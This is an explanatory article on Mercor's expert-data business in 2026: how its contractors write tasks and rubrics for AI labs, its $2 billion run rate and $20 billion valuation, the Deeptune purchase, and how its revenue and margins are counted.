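# Mercor in 2026: the $2 billion revenue run rate, the $20 billion valuation and the purchase of Deeptune

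## What is Mercor, and what happened in July 2026?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers, engineers and other professionals to produce material that AI companies use to train and test their models. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha started it in 2023, while they were in college. Its main customers are foundation model companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train large general-purpose AI models. People in the industry usually call these companies labs. The professionals work as contractors, and Mercor pays them by the hour or by the task.

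In July 2026 Mercor's chief executive, Foody, said that customers were paying the company at a rate of more than $2 billion a year. The same week, the company announced that it would buy a startup, Deeptune, and reporters learned that Mercor was talking to investors about a $20 billion valuation.

### From engineers for hire to expert data

The founders had known each other since their high school debate team. At a hackathon in São Paulo, they had the idea of finding good engineers abroad, placing them with companies, handling the logistics and taking a cut. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor passed on roughly 70% of that (Roytburg, 2025, *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire*). The engineers were mostly in India and the clients were American startups. According to Contrary Research, the founders at first matched them by hand from their dorm rooms,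 using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. By mid-2023 they could no longer keep up by hand, so they built software that interviewed each candidate by video for 20 minutes.

Mercor's turn toward AI training began that August, when a customer introduced the three students to the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The xAI founders wanted to know how the students had found so many engineers with strong mathematics and coding skills. xAI was not ready to buy anything, but the students came away convinced that labs would soon need many experts and that Mercor could already find and vet them. Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* bases this account on Foody's and Hiremath's recollections.

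They first went through a middleman. Scale AI, an established supplier of labeled data, took on more than 1,000 engineers through Mercor for its work with labs. The engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor soon began selling to AI companies directly. (This is the founders' version. Quinn's article appears on the website of Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Mercor, and it carries no reply from Scale.)

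Mercor still finds skilled people, screens them with software and keeps part of what the customer pays. Customers used to receive an engineer's time, but now they more often receive finished training material.

### One order, from request to invoice

Suppose a lab finds that its model does poorly when users ask it to review contracts. The model learned a good deal about law from the enormous amount of text it was first trained on. The lab now wants to improve the model's post-training, the later stage that teaches it to do tasks well. For that, the lab needs legal tasks and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The internet has little of either. Foody says in Quinn's article that no large body of online text sets out exactly what a model should do in fields like law, banking and consulting. So the lab orders the tasks from Mercor.

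The best public record of what happens next comes from two benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that Mercor built with experts from its own marketplace. A customer's order may differ in size and detail, but the product is much the same: tasks and the means of scoring them.

Mercor begins by finding experts, such as lawyers. It counts more than five million experts in its network, including those not working in a given week. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists more than 30,000 contractors active each week in its profile *Mercor*, but that count is evidently older, since it appears with a pool of only 300,000. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts were selected for the first benchmark. Each candidate had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Those who showed good knowledge and clear reasoning then took a paid test, lasting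 one to two hours, of their ability to write tasks and scoring guides. Mercor contracted those who passed and later dropped some whose work fell short.

Each lawyer then writes a task based on their own work. It consists of a prompt, which is the instruction the model will receive, and the documents needed to carry it out. A reviewer approves the prompt, rejects it or asks for changes. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, which tests agents (AI systems that carry out work in several steps using software). Of 160 legal tasks, 47 were legal research, 30 contract review, 24 risk assessment and 18 due diligence, and the rest covered work such as compliance reviews and drafting motions. The experts estimated that a professional would need 2.4 hours, on average, to complete one of the legal tasks.

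Once the prompt has passed review, the lawyer writes the rubric, a list of short statements about the answer that a grader can mark true or false. For a contract review, one statement might be "States that the cap on liability does not apply to fraud." Bencheck and colleagues compare these statements to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. They print a real example from finance, in which the task asks for the returns on the purchase of a heating-supplies wholesaler. The first criterion is that the answer gives the investors' annual return as 29.79%, with anything from 29.49% to 30.09% acceptable. Their legal cases had about 14 criteria each. An intelligent person with no legal training could apply most such rubrics. Writing one is harder, because the lawyer has to know what a competent answer must contain, and the lab is paying for that knowledge.

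For the agent benchmark, the experts also wrote a model answer to each task, called a gold output, and graded it against their own rubric. If the model answer fails, either the prompt or the rubric is wrong. Vidgen and colleagues also had experts do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, choosing experts who had not helped write or review them. They found a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or labeling of about one in ten, and then corrected such faults across the whole set. This gives some indication of how much error survives several rounds of review, at least on work that Mercor planned to publish under its own name.

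The lab can now use the delivery in either of two ways. It can test its model on the tasks, which people in the field call running an eval. Or it can train on them, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores every attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. With a rubric, the simplest score is a fraction:

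score = criteria met ÷ criteria in the rubric

An answer that meets 9 of 14 criteria scores 0.64, and one that meets 11 scores 0.79. Under a stricter rule that passes only answers meeting every criterion, both would score zero, and training would not favor the second. Vidgen and colleagues use the strict rule for their public ranking because their rubrics list only essentials, so a task with any of them missing is incomplete. They note, however, that the fractional score can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a study of rubrics as a training signal, adds that a model learns very little from a task it always gets right or always gets wrong, so part of the expert's job is to write tasks that fall between those extremes.

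There is some direct evidence that the quality of the rubric affects the finished model. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same small open model twice on 1,204 health questions, changing only the rubrics that supplied the score. When they tested both versions on 500 other questions, one did better at every checkpoint. Software had generated both sets of training rubrics, but the researchers graded the finished models with rubrics written by experts, so the result may not mean that labs can do without experts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* cites a measured gap of roughly 27 percentage points in accuracy between rubrics written by people and rubrics written by models, though that gap may well narrow.

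Grading needs few people once there is a rubric, because a second AI model can apply it. In the agent benchmark, a Google model gave about 125,000 true-or-false grades on the 480 tasks, and it agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time on a sample of 747 grades. A lab can therefore pay for a lawyer's judgment once and apply it many thousands of times, which partly explains why labs will pay professional rates for it. Experts do also sometimes rate a model's answers one by one or show it a better approach, which is how The Information, a technology news site, described Mercor's work in 2025.

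Mercor then bills the lab for the whole job and pays the lawyers from that money. According to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, contractors receive 60 to 70% of everything billed. That is close to the split on that first $500 a week.

### Run rate, ARR and gross revenue

Three terms come up whenever Mercor or the press describes the size of the business.

- **Gross revenue** is everything customers are billed, before the experts get their share.
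- **Run rate**, or annualized revenue, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It measures a pace, and no one has yet earned the money.
- **ARR**, annual recurring revenue, is strictly the yearly value of a company's subscriptions.

Suppose a lab pays Mercor $500,000 a month from January to May, and then $1 million in June. Mercor's gross revenue for the half-year is $3.5 million, and its run rate, which is June's revenue multiplied by 12, is $12 million. Both figures are correct, but the run rate would drop to zero if the lab ordered nothing in July. Strictly, Mercor's annual recurring revenue (ARR) from this customer is zero, because the lab buys batches of work, not a subscription.

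In practice, people use ARR and run rate interchangeably. Foody did so in July, when he told Fortune that the business had gone "from a $1 billion revenue run rate to $2 billion in ARR" (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Mercor's annualized figures have also, by most accounts, been gross. SiliconANGLE (2025) made that point in September 2025 about an earlier figure.

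### July 2026, day by day

Around 6 July, Foody wrote on X that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June (cited in Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). That run rate corresponds to about $167 million of billings in one month. Foody said the rate had doubled in four months.

On Thursday 9 July, Foody (2026) announced in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that Mercor was buying Deeptune, a New York startup that builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent attempts tasks and receives a score. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. Foody had also invested his own money in Deeptune in a funding round only months before, as he acknowledged in the announcement and in an interview with Lazarus the same morning. Neither company disclosed the price.

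Bloomberg also reported that day that Mercor was discussing a new investment at a valuation of about $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Mercor had told prospective investors that it already held at least one term sheet, a document in which an investor sets out the price and conditions it would accept. The Next Web and Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* warned that the talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing, but both were repeating Bloomberg's report, so they do not independently confirm it. The Information, which had its own sources, reported that Mercor hoped to raise $500 million. Nieva (2026) gave the same sum in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*, a Forbes article of 10 July, and expected the deal to close by the end of the month.

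On 21 July The Information published figures from Mercor's financial documents. (The date comes from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary published the next day.) Mercor had taken in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from foundation model companies. The figure Foody had posted two weeks earlier was one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, whereas the $614 million was actual revenue over six months.

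Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion on 10 November 2026. The new investment was larger and came later than Forbes had expected.

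## How did Mercor's revenue run rate reach $2 billion?

Mercor's run rate was about $1 million in spring 2024, $100 million in March 2025 and $2 billion in June 2026. Many of the figures in between come from Foody's posts on X and interviews. Because Mercor is private and doesn't have to publish accounts, the best check on his figures is the half-year revenue that The Information found in the company's financial documents. His 2025 figures are consistent with that revenue. The 2026 figures are consistent only if the run rate rose from $1 billion to $2 billion very late in the first half of the year, with almost half of the six months' revenue arriving in May and June.

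### The figures and who gave them

In February 2025 Mercor said that its revenue was $75 million a year. It had multiplied its latest month's revenue by 12, according to TechCrunch's *Sources: AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation* (2025). The next month Foody claimed a run rate of $100 million, up from $1 million 11 months earlier. In September a person familiar with the company told TechCrunch that it was approaching $450 million. Within days Foody was using a figure of $500 million. 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025), the page for a podcast interview of 15 September, credits him with reaching that figure from $1 million in 17 months.

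Counting back 11 months from March 2025 or 17 months from September 2025 gives the same starting date for the climb, April 2024. In July 2026 Foody told Lazarus that getting from $1 million to $2 billion had taken 24 months, which points to June 2024. Sacra says Mercor had reached $1 million by the end of 2023. The disagreement hardly matters, because a run rate of $1 million is only about $83,000 a month.

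| Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about $1 million | Foody, counting back from his later statements |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Sacra |
| February 2025 | $75 million | Mercor, to TechCrunch |
| March 2025 | $100 million | Foody, on X |
| Early September 2025 | about $450 million | An unnamed person, to TechCrunch |
| Mid-September 2025 | $500 million | Foody, in the 20VC interview |
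| End of 2025 | $760 million | Sacra |
| Early 2026 (month disputed) | $1 billion | Foody, to Lazarus |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | Foody, on X |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Sacra, an estimate |
| End of 2026 | $2.8 billion | Mercor's forecast to investors in mid-2026, according to 茄子 |

The documents provide a check on the 2025 rows. Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 was 70% more than its revenue for all of 2025, so the 2025 total was about $361 million (614 ÷ 1.7). If the run rate grew at a steady percentage from each row of the table to the next, Mercor's monthly revenues for 2025 would add up to about $320 million. The actual total was somewhat higher, so Foody does not seem to have picked unusually strong months that year.

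Some of the missing $40 million probably came in the autumn. Mercor was paying its experts $1.5 million a day in late October, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025), a summary of an interview with Foody. That is about $550 million a year. If the experts were getting their usual 60 to 70% of billings, customers were paying at an annual rate of $780 million to $910 million. Mercor may therefore have reached Sacra's year-end level two months early. Contrary Research's lower figure for October, $450 million, looks like September's carried forward.

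The 70% figure compares six months of revenue with twelve. 茄子 presents it as year-on-year growth, which would normally mean growth over the first half of 2025, and this makes Mercor's growth look far slower than it was. Judging by the table, Mercor took in only about $50 million to $60 million in the first half of 2025, so its half-year revenue grew at least tenfold.

### When did Mercor pass $1 billion?

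There are at least four accounts of when the run rate reached $1 billion. Foody told Lazarus in July 2026 that it had doubled in four months, which implies February or early March. The Information reported in July that it reached $1 billion in April. Lazarus writes in the same article that quotes Foody that the figure was $1 billion "last year". Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mercor News & Updates*, a page that tracks press coverage, includes a Forbes summary that gives the date as "in September", evidently meaning September 2025.

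September is the easiest month to rule out for the $1 billion run rate, at least as a level that Mercor sustained. That rate means $83 million a month, or $333 million from September to December, which would leave only $28 million of the year's $361 million for January to August. But Mercor was already making over $8 million a month in March, and at that pace it would have made $50 million from March to August alone. In mid-September, Foody also still gave the run rate as $500 million.

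Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, including $167 million in June. The remaining $447 million came from January to May, an average of about $89 million a month, which corresponds to a run rate of just under $1.1 billion. June's revenue was nearly twice that monthly average.

The table below shows three possible starting months, assuming revenue grew by the same percentage each month from when it reached $1 billion until June.

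| $1 billion reached in | Monthly growth needed | Revenue from that month through June | Left over for the earlier months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 19% | $607 million | $7 million for January |
| March | 26% | $487 million | $127 million, or $63 million a month |
| April | 41% | $368 million | $246 million, or $82 million a month |

February does not work. It would leave $7 million for January, when Mercor was making around $63 million a month by Sacra's year-end estimate.

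March fits the evidence well. It leaves $63 million a month for January and February, which matches Sacra's pace for the end of 2025, so Mercor would have had two flat months and then three of very fast growth. March also fits what Foody said, if he was counting back four months from early July.

The run rate could also have reached $1 billion in April. In that case, Mercor would have started the year at about $980 million and stayed near there for three months before doubling in two. 茄子 gives this some support, reporting that June's pace was double that at the start of the year. This timeline would also explain the conflicting dates, since one person could reasonably have rounded the figure up to $1 billion in December while another waited until April. The doubling probably began in March or April, but the public figures do not show which.

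All this assumes that Foody multiplied a full calendar month's revenue by 12, as Mercor did in February 2025. If he instead annualized revenue from the last week or two of June, June's total revenue was less than $167 million and the climb could have begun a little earlier.

The growth was very recent, whichever month is right. In both the March and April versions, May and June account for 46 to 49% of the half-year's revenue. Mercor billed customers roughly $920 million over the twelve months to the end of June, less than half of the $2 billion run rate Foody announced.

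Relying on a figure based on one month is risky in this business because orders come in bursts. In March 2025, Foody described how a lab can bring in many mathematicians for a math-focused training run and then wind the project down, according to another interview summary from TBPN Digest (2025). He said he therefore pays more attention to what the most sophisticated labs plan to invest in next than to revenue.

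### After June

Mercor expected growth to slow. It told investors that its run rate would be $2.8 billion at the end of 2026, 茄子 reports, citing The Information. Going from $2 billion to $2.8 billion in six months requires growth of about 6% a month, compared with 26% or more in the spring.

Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate was $3 billion at the end of October, but does not show how it reached that figure. If the estimate is right, Mercor beat the forecast with two months to spare, was billing about $250 million a month and had grown by nearly 11% a month since June. Foody gave no revenue figure when he announced the new funding on 10 November, and Riley's coverage that day still used the $2 billion from July, which is the latest figure from Mercor itself. Foody has publicized so many milestones that he might have been expected to mention $3 billion, though he may have had reasons not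 to.

Either path would bring Mercor's actual 2026 revenue close to the run rate it announced in mid-year. Steady growth from June to the $2.8 billion forecast would give about $1.8 billion for the year. Sacra's path, with no further growth after October, would give about $2 billion.

### Scale AI loses its neutrality

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Before the deal was final, Weinberg reported a price of $14.8 billion in *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake*. SiliconANGLE later reported $14.3 billion in *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025).

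Scale had also been selling to Meta's competitors. Each order shows a data supplier what a lab's models do badly and what the lab means to fix next. Labs that competed with Meta now had to wonder whether a company half-owned by Meta should have that information. Many of them left, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge by Dzieza and Field (2025). Mercor's founders were delighted. Hiremath said it was rare for a startup to see its biggest competitor "torpedoed overnight", according to Forbes' *AI's Next Job, Recruiting People to Train More AI* (2025).

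The timing of Mercor's growth suggests that the deal helped considerably. By 24 June Foody was reporting a surge of inquiries from new customers, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025). The agenda for his 20VC interview in September includes the line "We Quadrupled Since Scale was Acquired". If the run rate was $500 million by then, it had been about $125 million in June, up from $100 million in March. Growth would have been only around 8% a month that spring, then nearly 60% a month over the summer.

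Mercor's recruiting text on the job site Wellfound, *Mercor careers*, is consistent with this. It gives average weekly growth of 11% in July, 18% in August and 19% in September. At those rates, revenue would grow between fourfold and fivefold from the start of July to the middle of September. Both claims come from Mercor, so their agreement shows only that the company was consistent.

Mercor also told Forbes that summer that it had grown by nearly 60% every month for six months, which does not fit its revenue figures. Growth at that rate would be seventeenfold and would have turned March's $100 million into $1.7 billion by September. The rate is about right for the three months after the Scale deal, so perhaps the claim should have covered only those months.

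Other suppliers gained from Scale's trouble. Dzieza and Field report that demand tripled overnight at Handshake, a job site for college students and graduates that had recently begun selling expert data, and also spiked at Turing, a former staffing agency.

Even so, Scale's lost business cannot account for most of the $2 billion. Mercor had grown a hundredfold before Meta invested in Scale. Scale's entire revenue for 2024 was reportedly $870 million, so taking all of its customers would have brought Mercor less than halfway to its June 2026 run rate. Scale also kept many of those customers. Its interim chief executive said in September 2025 that it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and Scale told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the investment. The spring 2026 doubling also came at least nine months after the deal, and customers in a hurry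 to leave Scale would probably have switched sooner.

### Labs want more expert data

The larger cause is that labs are buying much more of this material than they used to. Investors and industry insiders gave Dzieza and Field a rough estimate of over $10 billion in spending for 2025, the vast majority of it by about five companies. No good statistics support that number, and investors in data companies have an interest in a large one. But spending does seem to be rising, and the increase began before the Scale deal. Palazzolo's *A Competitor of Scale AI Doubles Its Revenue, Thanks to Reasoning* (January 2025) tied one supplier's growth to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering.

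Labs train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which worked first in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer. Extending it to law or consulting requires rubrics written by experts. In a June 2025 interview summarized by TBPN Digest, Foody said that reinforcement learning has become so effective that models can master almost any test soon after it exists, so labs are limited by the supply of new tests. He said this was shifting demand from academics to working doctors, lawyers and bankers, who know what the job involves. Foody sells those tests, but his account fits what labs have been ordering.

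People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can easily take them 10 hours or more, and people in the data industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run. An order for 50,000 rubrics at 10 hours each would take 500,000 hours of expert time. At $85 an hour, roughly the average that Sacra reports for Mercor's experts, their pay would come to about $43 million, and the lab's bill to between $61 million and $71 million. That bill is about as much as Mercor was charging all its customers in a month at the end of 2025. Labs divide their orders among suppliers, and many rubrics surely take less time, but a few large projects could still double or halve Mercor's revenue within a few months.

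Handshake's figures are the best evidence that the whole market was still growing in 2026. Its run rate from AI training passed $150 million in November 2025, according to Dzieza and Field. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that the run rate had reached $550 million by January and nearly $1 billion by the spring. One of Mercor's closest competitors would not have been growing so fast if Mercor had simply been winning customers from its rivals.

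Foody gave Lazarus a simpler explanation for the growth in the spring, saying that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since March. That may be true of the labs he had in mind, but Meta had paused its work with Mercor after a data breach and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July.

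## How much of the $2 billion does Mercor keep?

Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, and the experts get the rest. At June's pace, Mercor's share would be roughly $660 million a year, from which it still has to pay salaries, computing bills and other overheads. But June was only one month, and over the twelve months to the end of June 2026, Mercor probably kept about $280 million.

### Where $100 from a customer goes

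If a lab pays Mercor $100 for legal tasks, Mercor usually keeps $30 to $40 and pays the rest to the lawyers who write and review them. The Next Web credits this range to The Information, and Sacra, which gives the same range, may have taken it from there too. On $2 billion a year, Mercor would keep $600 million to $800 million as net revenue.

The top of that range is probably too high. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after all the direct costs of delivering the work, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. If experts received 60%, Mercor must have spent another 7% of its billings on other direct costs, such as payment fees or AI models that check the experts' work. But 茄子 puts the experts' share at about two-thirds, which leaves almost nothing for such costs. At a 33% margin, Mercor would keep $660 million of $2 billion in billings a year. In June, it would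 have paid experts $112 million, or $3.7 million a day, and kept $55 million.

The same method gives a rough estimate of what Mercor has kept so far. Its margin in 2025 was about 27%, so it kept about $97 million of that year's $361 million. In the first half of 2026 it billed $614 million, probably $370 million to $400 million of it in the second quarter. If the first-quarter margin was between 27% and 33%, Mercor kept $190 million to $200 million in those six months, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Adding what it kept in the second half of 2025 gives the $280 million.

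### Principal or agent?

Mercor might report either $100 or $33 in revenue from that $100 invoice. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, a company that sells a service in its own right is a principal. It reports the customer's whole payment as revenue and the experts' pay as a cost. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an agent and reports just its fee as revenue.

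Here is the same invoice under both treatments, if the experts get $67 and Mercor has no other direct costs:

| | Mercor as principal | Mercor as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $33 |
| Direct costs | $67 | $0 |
| Gross profit | $33 | $33 |
| Gross margin | 33% | 100% |

Mercor has $33 to spend under either accounting treatment. Its financial documents must use the gross treatment, because they report a 33% margin, and a margin on net revenue would be close to 100%. But those documents are for investors, and Mercor's audited accounts could differ.

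Mercor counts as a principal if it controls the service before the customer receives it. The standard gives three signs of control. A principal usually has the main responsibility for delivering what the contract promises, bears the risk of loss before or after delivery, and can set the price. These signs help accountants judge who has control, but meeting two of the three isn't enough to decide the question. Accountants also have to apply the test to each promise in a contract, so one company can be a principal for some of its sales and an agent for others.

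Whether Mercor counts as a principal depends largely on what the lab has ordered. If the lab orders 2,000 legal tasks with rubrics, Mercor selects the lawyers, checks their work and assembles the results into one delivery. No single lawyer could supply that, and the lab would complain to Mercor if the tasks were bad. Under ASC 606, a company that combines other people's work into something larger that it sells is normally a principal. If the lab asks for ten engineers and directs them itself, Mercor mostly introduces them and handles the payments. Sacra's *Mercor Captures High-Skill AI Labor* compares Mercor to Upwork, a marketplace that uses software to match and pay remote freelancers, and to a staffing firm that selects people more carefully. Staffing firms usually report the full bill as revenue even when the client directs the worker. But the comparison is weaker because staffing firms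 generally employ the people they send out, while Mercor's experts are contractors.

The evidence on risk is thin because Mercor's contracts are private. Mercor bears risk if it owes a lawyer for ten hours' work that the lab then refuses to pay for, but very little if it engages experts only after an order arrives and the lab must pay for every hour they log. Forbes reported internal fraud at Mercor involving manipulated bonus payments. According to Sacra, Mercor responded that it had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. This suggests customers were not expected to cover the loss, though it is weak evidence of who pays in ordinary disputes over quality. Mercor would also bear risk on any data it produces before it has a buyer, and the page on which Foody announced the November funding links to a catalog of "off-the-shelf data".

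Sacra says Mercor typically charges a 30% recruiting fee for direct placements, adjusted for the candidate and the industry. A fixed percentage looks like an agent's commission. But Sacra also says that pay rates are set separately for each engagement, and if Mercor agrees separate prices with the lab and the lawyer, it is acting like a principal. The rise in its gross margin from 27% to 33% fits separate pricing better than a fixed commission, although a change in the mix of work could also have caused it.

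So gross treatment seems right for finished tasks. Net treatment is easier to defend where Mercor finds a person and the customer does the rest. Mercor has not published its audited accounting policy, so outsiders can't tell which work it records gross and which net, or how much of the $2 billion comes from each.

### How Uber, Upwork and OpenAI count

Uber reports both its revenue and the total that customers pay, which it calls gross bookings. In the second quarter of 2025, its revenue was $12.7 billion, according to Peers in *Uber Leads Gig Economy Pack*. Uber's own results for that quarter give gross bookings of $46.8 billion, so revenue was about 27% of what customers paid. If Uber had announced its size the way Mercor does, using the total that customers pay, it would have claimed an annual pace of $187 billion instead of $51 billion.

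Even Uber's revenue is partly gross. In 2022 Uber became responsible to passengers in Britain for the ride itself, so it began counting the whole British fare as revenue and the driver's pay as a cost. This raised its reported revenue without any change in the passengers, cars or drivers.

Upwork is closer to Mercor's line of business. Clients spent about $4 billion through it in 2024, and its revenue was $769 million, or 19% of that. Upwork acts as an agent for most of this work. In its smaller managed service, it takes responsibility for the finished job, hires freelancers to do it, and reports the client's full payment as revenue. Mercor's finished tasks resemble the managed service, and its direct placements resemble the rest of Upwork. Mercor could therefore be right to report gross revenue and still, like Uber, show the amount it keeps beside the amount it bills.

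The choice caused some confusion about OpenAI's revenue in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put the figure at $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* also gave the lower figure, citing a person familiar with the matter.

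OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of business. Its $70 billion included its partners' share of sales because investors had wanted to compare it with Anthropic. When OpenAI sells through certain partners, it records only its own share of the sale. Anthropic records everything the customer pays through a cloud provider and lists the provider's cut as an expense. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the difference depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Mercor's accountants have to answer much the same questions.

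Counting gross revenue made OpenAI look 40% larger, but it makes Mercor look about three times as large because experts take a much bigger share of Mercor's sales than partners take of OpenAI's.

### Can Mercor keep more than half?

Mercor expects to keep a growing share of its billings. The figures below come from an article by 茄子 that summarizes The Information's report on the company's documents and cites that report for the forecasts.

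| Period | Gross margin | Direct costs per $100 billed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 27% | $73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $67 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 46% | $54 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 56% | $44 |

The 33% is the most reliable of these figures, since it matches what others report about expert pay. The 27% is slightly outside the usual range, so either experts received more than 70% in 2025 or Mercor had other direct costs. The forecasts are less reliable, because 茄子's article is secondhand and misdescribes the growth in revenue, and because Mercor made them while it was asking investors for money. The Information quotes the fundraising memo as saying of the founders' school debating career, "Not surprisingly, they were national champions", and a memo this promotional probably doesn't contain the company's most cautious projections.

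茄子 says that Mercor expects its margin to rise with scale and with a change in its mix of business. Scale alone does little for gross margin, because selling twice as many lawyer-written tasks means paying for twice as many hours of lawyers' time. Growth spreads the cost of offices and managers over more sales, but gross margin excludes those costs. For the margin to reach 46%, what Mercor pays, what it charges or what it sells has to change.

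If prices stayed the same, Mercor would have to cut its direct costs for each piece of work by 19% to reach a 46% gross margin, and by 34% to reach 56%. Cutting pay by those percentages would lower the average expert's rate from about $85 an hour to $69 or $56. Many would leave, particularly as Handshake and other suppliers are recruiting the same kinds of people. If costs stayed the same, Mercor would have to raise prices by 24% to reach 46%, or by 52% to reach 56%, and labs can get quotes from those rivals.

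Saving experts' time looks more promising. If an AI model drafts a rubric and a lawyer corrects it, ten hours of work might become eight. The lawyer's hourly rate doesn't change, so the direct cost falls by a fifth, and the price stays the same if Mercor charges by the rubric. That would be enough for the 2027 forecast. However, Mercor's customers make these AI models and know how much time they save, so they may expect much of the saving for themselves. Mercor also gains nothing from this on work it bills by the hour.

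The other possibility is to sell products that need few new expert hours. Once experts have built a simulated workplace, a lab's agents can practice in it many times, and Mercor can sell a ready-made set of tasks to several customers. Suppose products like these had a gross margin of 80%, as good software does, while ordinary expert work stayed at 33%. They would have to make up 28% of revenue for the overall margin to reach 46%, and 49% for it to reach 56%. So to meet the 2030 forecast, about half of Mercor's revenue would have to come from products much more like software than what it mostly sells today. Deeptune may help, though simulated workplaces also need experts to write the tasks, and a lab may pay less for data that its competitors can buy too.

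Mercor's margin rose by about six points between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. To meet the 2027 forecast, it would have to rise another 13 points, from 33% to 46%, within about a year and a half. At the $2.8 billion run rate Mercor forecast for the end of 2026, a 33% margin would leave $924 million a year, and a 46% margin would leave nearly $1.3 billion.

Accounting changes could also raise the margin. If Mercor began to report direct placements net, its revenue would fall and its margin would rise, even though it kept the same amount of money. Margin can also rise when an AI model replaces a human reviewer. The reviewer's pay is a direct cost, but a company might record the bill for the model under general operating expenses. Gross margin would then improve even if the model cost as much as the reviewer.

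### Is Mercor profitable?

Mercor told Forbes that it made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025. Its revenue in those months was about $50 million to $60 million, so it earned 10 to 12 cents on each dollar billed. At a 27% gross margin, it would have kept around $15 million after direct costs. Its other expenses would then have been about $9 million, which is plausible for a young company with a small staff. Mercor had also raised $100 million that February, and interest on that cash could account for $1 million or $2 million of the profit.

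The figure is hard to judge further because "profit" may or may not account for tax or the cost of shares given to employees. Mills gives the same warning about Anthropic, whose reported operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 left out pay in stock.

For 2026, the only information is Sacra's statement that Mercor was reportedly profitable "on a free-cash-flow basis" early in the year. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying its running costs and buying equipment. Sacra gives neither an amount nor the original source. Even if the statement is right, free cash flow at a company like Mercor depends heavily on when customers pay. If Mercor pays its experts a month before the labs pay Mercor, it would need about $112 million of its own cash to cover the gap at June's pace, and each jump in orders would widen it. If labs pay in advance, fast growth brings in cash before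 Mercor has earned it. In either case, one good or bad quarter would be weak evidence of whether the underlying work makes money.

The claim also predates the spring, when revenue doubled and Mercor faced a data breach and the lawsuits that followed. No profit figure for the first half of 2026 has become public.

In November 2026 Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. Inference means running trained AI models, and companies usually pay for it by the amount of text the models process and generate. Foody said the spending pays for itself by making Mercor's team better at their jobs, but he gave no dollar amounts.

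Sacra lists more than 400 full-time employees. If 400 people earned an average of $200,000, salaries would cost roughly $80 million a year and inference $240 million. The total, $320 million, is about half of the $660 million a year Mercor was keeping at June's pace. Sacra's count may well be old, since Mercor opened offices in New York and London during the year. With 800 employees on the same average salary, the two items would cost $640 million, nearly all of what Mercor was keeping. Mercor could better afford that if Sacra's estimate of a $3 billion run rate in October is right, because a 33% margin would then leave it about $1 billion a year.

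Some of the inference bill may already be among the direct costs, in which case this calculation counts that part twice. Still, inference is probably one of Mercor's largest expenses after expert pay. The public figures are compatible with Mercor making a good profit or spending most of what it keeps on growth.

### The trouble with calling it ARR

Investors pay a lot for annual recurring revenue because it helps them predict next year's revenue. A software company with $2 billion of ARR has customers under contract, most of whom will renew, so it can expect to take in most of that sum again without finding new customers. It also commonly has a gross margin of 75 to 80%, which leaves $1.5 billion or more. Someone who assumes that Mercor's "$2 billion in ARR" is like that of such a company will think Mercor keeps more than twice as much as it does, and will wrongly expect the revenue to recur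 without new orders.

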